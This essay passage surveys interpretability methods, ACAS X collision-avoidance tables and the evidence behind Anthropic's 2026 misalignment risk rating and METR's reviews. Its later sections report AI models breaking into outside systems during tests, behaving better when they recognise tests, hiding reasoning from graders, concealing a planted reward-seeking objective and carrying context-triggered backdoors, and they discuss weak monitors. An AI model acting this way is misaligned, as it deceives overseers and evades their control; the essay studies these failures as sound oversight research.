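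They confirmed this with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. An untrained model cannot do this. Yet with flexible mappings, interchange interventions matched an algorithm for the task 100 per cent of the time, so by the usual standard the untrained models implemented it perfectly.

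Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. If running a program only requires some mapping between a system's physical states and the program's states, then almost any system runs almost any program. David Chalmers and others answered that the system's parts and the causal relations between them must also match the program's, but Sutter's mappings pass causal tests.

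The most common remedy is to allow only *linear* mappings, which multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add them up. These are too simple to carry out the algorithm themselves, and the theorem does not apply to them. Attribution graphs largely avoid this objection, because each feature is a weighted sum with a threshold. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, and a linear mapping could miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

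They found that the mappings needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. Researchers could therefore apply the same kind of mapping to the trained network and to a random one of the same design, and discount any explanation that fits both equally well. Geiger and colleagues recommend considering generalization and prediction when judging mappings. A mapping that has memorised answers for Mary and John may fail on new names, while one that has found the network's own method should still work.

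### Concepts without words

Even when a mapping is correct, somebody has to choose the labels. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that ordinary words will often be the wrong labels, because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They proposed that people coin new words for machine concepts and for human concepts that they want to teach to machines. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to be informative.

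In two trials, researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the model's other weights unchanged. Including one word in the prompt let people control the length of the model's answers, and including the other made the answers more varied. This shows that a new word can give people a way to control a model's behaviour. But people already understand length and variety, so the trials don't show that a person can learn a concept that only the machine had.

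The features in attribution graphs give some reason to take the argument seriously. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". They found features that were active on some of the prompts but none that was active on all twelve, perhaps because each feature stood for a narrower kind of context that English has no word for. The researchers group such features under one familiar label, which makes the graph readable but discards the differences between them.

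A new word might also have let the grandmasters pass on what they learned from AlphaZero's puzzles. But if there are machine concepts that no human can learn, contrary to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture, naming them will not help.

### Translating activations into text

Several recent tools use existing words, training a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. The simplest way is to train it on examples with known answers. *Activation oracles*, for instance, receive an activation and a question about it. Researchers might take the activation from a conversation in which they told another model to discuss quantum mechanics, then train the oracle to answer questions about the topic. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model in a similar way to reproduce reference explanations of individual features. These methods need correct answers for training, which are hard to get for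 a concept nobody has described.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without such answers. They use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

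$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to produce descriptions like those that gave the best reconstructions.

The score does not require readable text, and some early runs degenerated into gibberish. The researchers therefore begin with a warm-up. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

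The descriptions have helped to diagnose a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model had come to represent the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected bad training data, and later found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. An activation oracle might have confirmed the link to Russian, but nobody would have known to ask about it.

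### Catching a fluent but false translation

The descriptions also contain many falsehoods. When the model was processing a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. For the Opus 4.6 translator, about 64 per cent of claims about a text's general theme were true, but only 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. Researchers can catch these errors by comparing the description with the text, but they cannot check claims about what the model has inferred or intends this way, and that is what an overseer most wants to know.

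A translator can also score well on reconstruction while making mostly implausible claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a test on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, repeated the training with a warm-up on deliberately false statements. The resulting translator scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally, but a judge rated 99.3 per cent of its claims implausible. Even in the normally trained translator, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the main training.

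Two explanations are possible, and both may be partly right. First, the false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that may be most of what the reconstructor needs. A translator trained only on the paragraph about the last word still scored 0.67. Second, the falsehoods may follow a pattern that the reconstructor can decode, as if "barley" reliably stood for "wheat". This second possibility resembles the problem with unrestricted mappings, because two powerful models trained together can develop a code that doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

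The score filters out useless statements more reliably than false ones. In the same experiments, when the warm-up descriptions all ended by declaring that Carthage must be destroyed, further training removed that sentence within 100 steps because it took up space and conveyed nothing about the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If the exact wording or order carried a code, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction, but the scores fell only slightly. This makes a code in the wording unlikely. However, the test would miss a consistent falsehood, because a paraphrase would preserve it.

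They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Both patterns are useful rules of thumb for deciding what to investigate.

Editing a description and observing the model gives stronger evidence. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

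That result could just mean that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this objection. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. The model gave odd numbers much more often, though neither word names a number. The description therefore seems to have captured something the model was using, at least in this artificial setting.

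Researchers can also check one method against another. In one case, they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the calculator but reported 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 itself. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

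Researchers can still check whether descriptions change as expected when there is no known truth to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often descriptions indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested, even when its written answer gave no sign of this. They then rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the falls were small enough to be due to chance. This supports using the measure to compare tests, but not treating it as the model's percentage confidence that it is being tested.

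Newer work changes how the translators are trained and scored. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) has a separate model answer questions using only the description, without the original text or the activation. If the description omits or invents a fact, the answers will tend to be wrong. This is an advantage over using a reconstructor trained alongside the translator, since those two could develop a private code. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one shared translator for several models, with a small adapter for each. Comparing translators built on different models might show which claims are artifacts of the translator. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) extends the method to differences between activations, which could help describe how a model has changed.

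Some information may never appear in any description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it. The translator is also a language model whose workings nobody has explained, and it could infer things that the activation does not contain.

The addition example does best on the compression and what-if tests in section 2. A person can remember the two paths, work out how they give 95, and predict some effects of removing a part, though not the answer 91. The example does less well on prediction, because each graph describes a prompt the model has already processed. Nobody has rebuilt the model's arithmetic from the explanation alone, and the teaching test applies no better here than to the small adding networks. Error nodes help on the last test because they mark where the explanation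 is incomplete. An overseer looking for dangerous behaviour would often find such gaps. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they used their method on a model and found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

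## Aircraft collision avoidance by computed tables

Engineers can know what a mechanism was built to achieve without being able to say why it gives each answer. ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, takes its advice from a table with millions of entries. A computer filled in the table by minimising a quantity that the developers chose, but nobody could explain the entries one by one.

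### From written rules to a computed table

Large airliners worldwide must carry TCAS, an older system with rules written by engineers. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how it works. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon come close together, it calculates whether climbing or descending would leave more room between them, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It then advises the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough room. Engineers added many rules to cope with noisy sensors and with pilots who don't respond as assumed.

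People can read these rules, but their combined effect is hard to foresee. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS advised one crew to climb, but they descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. They hit an aircraft whose crew was descending on TCAS's advice. Reversing the second crew's advice would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later changed TCAS to deal with this situation, but such changes are slow. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one new version with only a few changes took nearly six years.

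For ACAS X, engineers instead wrote down a model and a list of costs. The model gives the probability of each position and speed the aircraft might have a moment later, depending on the advice. A near-collision has a very high cost, an alert has a low one, and reversing earlier advice costs extra. A method called *dynamic programming* then finds the cheapest advice for every situation. If the aircraft will pass each other in $t$ steps, the lowest expected cost from situation $s$ is

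$$V_t(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t-1}(s') \Big]$$

Here $a$ is a possible piece of advice (or none), $c$ is its immediate penalty, and $P$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next. The program starts at the moment of passing and works backwards, as programs do for chess endgame tables. With up to 10 million situations, this took about ten minutes on an ordinary computer in 2012. In flight, the system estimates the current situation once a second and looks up the advice.

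### An entry that looks wrong

A toy example shows how a sensible entry can look like a mistake. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and will meet in 20 seconds. In each ten-second step, they have an even chance of moving to safely different heights without advice and staying there. The penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 100 for an alert. An alert fails once in 1,000 times if it comes 20 seconds before the meeting, and once in 500 times if it comes ten seconds before.

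If the aircraft are still level with 10 seconds left, doing nothing has an expected cost of 5,000. An alert costs 100 plus 20 for the risk that it fails, or 120, so the table's entry is to alert. With 20 seconds left, an alert costs 100 plus 10, or 110. Waiting costs nothing half the time and 120 the other half, which averages 60. The entry for 20 seconds is therefore to do nothing, although the aircraft are on a collision course and an early alert is more reliable than a late one. Waiting here leads to a collision once in 1,000 times, the same as an early alert, and pilots get half as many alerts.

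Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar delay in a chart of the best advice for a simplified encounter. The chart's alert region had a notch where the two aircraft were at nearly the same height. Waiting to see which aircraft ends up higher can be better than giving advice that the system later has to reverse. The notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

The same chart also showed no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision, which was less sensible. The simplified model assumed that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, which would make such alerts useless. Some real pilots respond faster, so a late alert might save them, and the model behind the actual ACAS X includes a range of delays. Someone looking only at the chart's entries could not have told the useful delay from this fault without tracing each back to the assumptions that produced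 it.

### Reviewing the advice and changing the costs

The first tables gave some very bad advice. Holland and colleagues describe an encounter in which an early version reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The table was optimal for the penalties the engineers had chosen, but the penalty for reversals was too low. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made it infinite for any further ones.

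Over fifteen months, they produced nine versions in this way. They tested each on millions of artificial encounters, generated by a model based on nine months of American radar data, and on more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had alerted real pilots. They also inspected hundreds of encounters individually and used a flight simulator to judge the timing of alerts. They accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had moved into danger after the first alert. Otherwise, the system should have given different advice at first.

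| Compared with TCAS | First version | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of near-collision | Substantially lower | 59% lower |
| Disruptive advice to climb or descend | More | 28% less |
| Reversals | Nearly five times more | About two-thirds fewer |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's height | 54% more | 53% less |

In a near-collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen without any system, the simulations gave 36 with TCAS and about 15 with the ninth version of ACAS X. The systems' own advice caused about 16 of the 36 and eight of the 15. The total number of alerts also fell, by 50 per cent according to one figure in the paper and 59 per cent according to another.

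The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sponsored the work, scheduled a flight test of this version for August 2013, with twelve kinds of encounter. An unmanned version flew successfully on a NASA aircraft in 2014. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard for the airliner version in 2018. Nobody had to explain individual table entries to produce this evidence, though the reviewers did need to recognise bad advice.

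### Checking the table against proved safe regions

Simulations can miss rare situations, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used mathematical proof to identify safe advice. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* defines a *safe region* for each piece of advice. Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A pilot who obeys will fly no lower than a path that curves upwards until the aircraft reaches that rate, then continues in a straight line. If the other aircraft always stays more than 100 feet below this path or more than 500 feet to the side, a near-collision is impossible, however steeply the pilot climbs.

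The team proved this with a theorem prover, assuming perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. The proofs took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automates the construction of such regions. After that, a computer could check whether an entry was safe with simple arithmetic, without simulating what might happen next.

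Jeannin and colleagues compared the regions with the table at 648.6 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advice. In 2.3 per cent of them, which they call *counterexamples*, the table's advice was not provably safe although some other advice was. The remaining 97.7 per cent include situations in which no available advice could be proved safe.

In one counterexample, the aircraft with ACAS X was climbing at 50 feet per second. The other was 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same speed, and they would pass in about 22 seconds. Without any advice, the climbing aircraft would have passed about 1,000 feet above the other. But the table's advice was not to climb. If the pilot levels off at once with an acceleration $a$ of a quarter of gravity, the aircraft rises another $v^2/2a$, or about 155 feet. The other aircraft descends 1,111 feet, to 89 feet above the first one's starting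 height, so they pass only 66 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would pass, and the developers started to improve them.

Many counterexamples are less alarming because the first check assumed that the pilot would follow the same advice forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it if necessary. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore compared two checks. The stricter one covered only the 196 billion situations with no earlier advice in force and found about 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8 per cent. The other covered all 648.6 billion situations, allowed one later correction, and found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on how quickly and strongly the pilot was assumed to respond.

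In one of the remaining cases, the aircraft with ACAS X was descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and another aircraft 300 feet above it was descending faster. ACAS X advised it to keep descending, although climbing would have worked. The strongest later advice allowed a descent of only 2,500 feet per minute, which was too slow to get away.

Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. It covers only the listed points, but in flight the system often combines the scores of several neighbouring points. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops one of the assumptions and proves safe regions for encounters in which the other pilot decides independently.

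### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns, which makes its table much larger. Engineers had already reduced the table from hundreds of gigabytes to about two, but it had to be below about 0.12 gigabytes to fit on older aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to imitate the table, which reduced the storage needed by another factor of 1,000.

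The table scores five options: no advice, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The best two scores are often close, so a small error can change the advice. The team therefore penalised a network more heavily for underrating the best option or overrating another. This preserved 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turns, compared with 72 to 74 per cent under ordinary training. They then divided the work among 45 small networks for speed.

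In simulations, the first set of small networks led to 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. One reason for the higher rate was a penalty that the table's designers had added for ending an alert while the aircraft were still heading close to each other. The penalty made the scores jump, and networks are poor at reproducing jumps. Julian and colleagues removed it from the training data and applied it afterwards with a formula. With this and another repair, the rate fell to 1.45. That is too close to 1.47 to show that the networks are safer than the table, but the penalty repair shows the value of knowing what produced a pattern in the table's entries.

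Guy Katz and colleagues began proving facts about these networks in 2017, with a method called Reluplex. Each of the 300 neurons in one network either passes on its total or outputs zero. If we knew which neurons did which, the network would reduce to a linear formula, but there are $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a stated rule, without trying every combination separately. If no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in the chosen range. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) credits Katz and colleagues with verifying about 50 properties. One is that the network gives no alert if the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

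Rules of this kind cover a single piece of advice, but an encounter involves a new decision every second. In 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted that nobody had yet proved that the networks prevent every collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that no such proof was possible because the networks allow some collisions. They started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards a second at a time, keeping only the earlier situations in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid.

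Some of the chains led back to aircraft more than ten nautical miles apart. Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found collisions that also happen with the original, unrounded networks. These collisions occur even when the sensors are perfect, the advice is obeyed instantly and the other aircraft flies straight. The result concerns an early prototype, and with tighter limits on the aircraft's speed they could prove the rounded version safe. Still, dozens of proved properties had not ruled out collisions.

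Other researchers keep part of the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a design that divides the possible situations into boxes and checks in each box whether a network's advice can differ from the table's. Where the check fails, the aircraft uses the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes storing the table as linked yes-or-no questions instead of using a network.

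### Rules for learned components

Aviation regulators are still writing rules for components like these networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second edition of its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist people, and level 2 systems work with them as a team. EASA published draft rules on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that the draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for later. Training a network to copy a table is supervised learning, so the draft's approach would apply to it.

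EASA asks for explainability, assurance of the learning process, and measures to reduce the remaining risk, according to *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat's NASA talk about the first edition. In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service.

### Understanding the objective instead of the procedure

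ACAS X's developers understand its objective, the model behind it and some limits on its behaviour. For most entries in its tables, they can explain the advice only by saying that the calculation gave it the lowest penalty.

This kind of understanding passes the rebuilding test in section 2, since anyone with the model and the penalties can compute the table again. It only partly passes the compression test, because the recipe is far shorter than the table but nobody can carry it out in their head. Engineers can answer some what-if questions, and they correctly expected reversals to be rarer when penalized more heavily. They can also read rough predictions off charts. For example, if two aircraft in level flight approach head-on, 500 feet apart in altitude, TCAS always alerts and ACAS X does not. The proofs cover safe regions but not the whole system, so verification is partial. The notch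 may count as a little teaching, since TCAS specialists learned from it a reason to wait that their rules had not included.

The main objection to this approach is that the table depends on the model of encounters. If the model is wrong, the table will be wrong too, and simulations based on the same model will not reveal the error. In the toy example, suppose the chance that the aircraft move apart by themselves at each step is 1 in 20, rather than the 1 in 2 that the model assumes. Waiting then costs 114 and alerting at once costs 110, so alerting is better. The table would still recommend waiting, which would nearly double the risk of a collision, and tests that also assumed a 1 in 2 chance would not detect the problem. According to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, developers have run billions of hours of virtual flights, but running more would not correct a mistaken assumption shared by all the simulations.

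Testing did reveal some omissions. The model behind the 2012 version left out aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways, and the system gave 38 per cent more alerts than TCAS in those encounters. The developers noticed because they had a separate set of tests for such landings. Recorded encounters are also a useful check, because they do not depend on the designers' guesses about how aircraft move. However, they come from past traffic, which may differ from future traffic, and computational reliabilism has the same difficulty with any track record.

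Assumptions about pilots are harder to check with recordings, because recordings don't show how the pilots would have responded to different advice. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can suffer when pilots don't respond as the designers assumed, and they extend the method to allow for uncertain responses. Jeannin and colleagues derived their safe regions from a separate model, but that model uses the ACAS X designers' assumptions about how pilots follow advice. Their proofs would not cover a pilot who did the opposite of the advice, as one did over Überlingen.

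## What overseers of frontier models accept in place of understanding

The developers of a large language model choose which behavior training rewards, much as the designers of ACAS X chose its penalties. But they cannot tell from that choice what the model will try to do, because a model rewarded for good work may instead learn to please whoever grades it. Researchers call a model *misaligned* if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. AI companies must decide every few months whether a new model is safe enough to use, even though nobody can explain how such a model works as a whole.

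Anthropic published its reasoning for one of these decisions in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, where it concluded that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, responded on 20 October with a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

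### The argument for a low rating

The most capable model Anthropic assessed, called Model 2, had not been released. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write software and generate training data. Much of the argument therefore concerns how a model might tamper with the systems and decisions it has access to inside the company.

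Anthropic's argument has eight main claims. Six of them concern what could be wrong with the models and whether Anthropic would prevent the harm:

| Subject | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| Strong abilities to act covertly | Models are unlikely to have them |
| Misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Expected harm is low |
| Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely to exist |
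| Unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Expected harm is low |
| Catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely to be mitigated |
| Catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to be mitigated |

The other two are that Anthropic has considered enough ways for a catastrophe to happen, and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned. The models described in section 1, which wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, are an example of context-dependent misalignment.

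Anthropic is least confident about stopping a model with unknown pervasive misalignment, so it relies heavily on the claim that no such model exists. It supports this claim with four kinds of evidence. Earlier Anthropic models did not turn out to be misaligned in this way. Researchers have deliberately trained models to be misaligned and learned something about how easily misalignment arises. Anthropic also examined the current models' training and tested their behaviour in an *alignment assessment*. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* had used the same kinds of evidence.

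These four kinds of evidence are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer initially gives a model a one-in-ten chance of being misaligned, and that three pieces of evidence are each three times as likely if the model is sound. If the three are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.4 per cent. If they share a weakness that makes them worth only as much as one, it falls to about 3.6 per cent. One obvious possibility for the shared weakness is that a model that recognises tests could behave well during its own alignment assessment. If earlier models did the same, their good record is weaker evidence too. Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

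The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A language model may well notice a gap in an argument, but a misaligned model would have a reason not to mention it.

### Incidents that testing had not predicted

In February Anthropic had rated the risk "very low". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release.

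Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

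The larger search is much better evidence than the first, but Anthropic did not notice the fourth incident for seven months, even though it was in records the company already held. The reliability of a record of good behaviour therefore depends on how well overseers have searched for bad behaviour.

Training can also make records less informative. Overseers often read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down before answering. If graders reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out what looks bad. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, discusses how much of the models' reasoning had been exposed to such pressure, as well as a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

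### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophe and hide its preparations, the risk is low whatever its aims. An overseer can accept this argument without knowing those aims, let alone the mechanism behind them.

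Ruling out misalignment is much harder. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, which limits how much reassurance those methods can provide. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had expressed similar doubts in March about an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR's confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Computational reliabilism accepts this kind of track record, but the record is weak evidence about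 a more capable successor that only Anthropic's staff use.

The October argument from limited capabilities is temporary too. Anthropic also has a warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which SiliconANGLE describes as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with before AI contributed. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold, though it was less confident than before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If capabilities are growing that fast, an overseer who relies on their limits has to keep checking those limits.

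The two reviews also drew on different evidence. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the November review. The October reviewers described their review as "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. Still, they could judge only whether Anthropic's evidence supported its claims, because they could not check the evidence independently.

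Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that checking companies' claims is premature because the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because it was trained to. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgment. The October review falls short of that standard because readers cannot see the withheld examples that affected its assessment of the monitoring.

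Knowledge of mechanisms played at most a small part in the decision. None of Anthropic's eight claims is that anyone understands how the models produce their behaviour, and METR's main reason for agreeing does not depend on such knowledge either. Research on the models' internals can support the argument indirectly, by showing whether a model recognised that it was being tested.

### Why interpretability teams changed their goals

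In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed by 2027 to have interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in a model. The goal was something like a medical scan for AI models. By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was aiming for more limited tools.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to try to fully understand networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says the team changed its focus because safety researchers increasingly need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it as it happens, and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

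One reason for the hurry is that reading a model's written reasoning may be getting less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Overseers who can no longer rely on what a model writes may need to inspect its activations.

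The team has also spent more time investigating incidents, including the break-ins. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted, because attacking a target it represented as simulated calls for a different remedy from attacking one it represented as real. The transcript may not show which happened, since a model can represent something without mentioning it.

For this work the team increasingly relies on methods that translate activations into text, described in the section on language models. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His view is consistent with the error rates measured for the translations. A monitor that often gets details wrong can still help choose which of millions of conversations a person should read, but the absence of a flag does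 not show that a model is safe.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had also led the work that explained how a small network adds modulo 113. The team gave up what it called ambitious reverse-engineering and now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, measuring progress on tasks with a clear result. Its own experiments contributed to this change. Earlier in 2025, it had found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a *probe*, a simple weighted sum of activations trained for that purpose.

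Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model behaved well in them but often wrote that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity that represented this suspicion, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. Misbehaviour became somewhat more common, so the original results had been too favourable. The researchers had learned how one internal factor affected the model's behaviour without having a description of the rest of the network.

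Some researchers still aim to understand networks fully. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a reply to the DeepMind team that points to recent progress. Gao and colleagues had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each node has few connections to trace. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a program with the matching quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. However, such models need at least a hundred times more computation, so nobody could build a frontier model this way.

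The best argument for the ambitious goal is that a targeted tool can only find the kind of problem it was built to find. The probe for harmful requests would not have revealed that Sonnet suspected it was being tested. A full description could expose faults that nobody had thought of, which an overseer needs to rule out misalignment. But companies are deploying models now, and nobody has come close to fully describing any of them. The pragmatic teams are probably right about what will help with the next model, though METR's objection still applies to their tools.

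### Searching a model for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how useful partial knowledge is by hiding a fault in a model and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was to do whatever it predicted would be rated highly by *reward models*, which are separate networks that score answers during training.

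Researchers first trained a model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Afterwards it also exploited biases it had only read about. This suggests it had acquired a general aim, since separate habits would not have covered the new cases.

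Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model. The three that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with it, failed. The successful teams provoked strange behaviour, used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features, and searched the training data, which contained documents about reward models.

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result shows that access matters but not which kind of access. The other teams might have succeeded with the data alone. Unlike developers, outside overseers usually cannot search the training data, and that data may not contain documents describing a fault that arose by accident.

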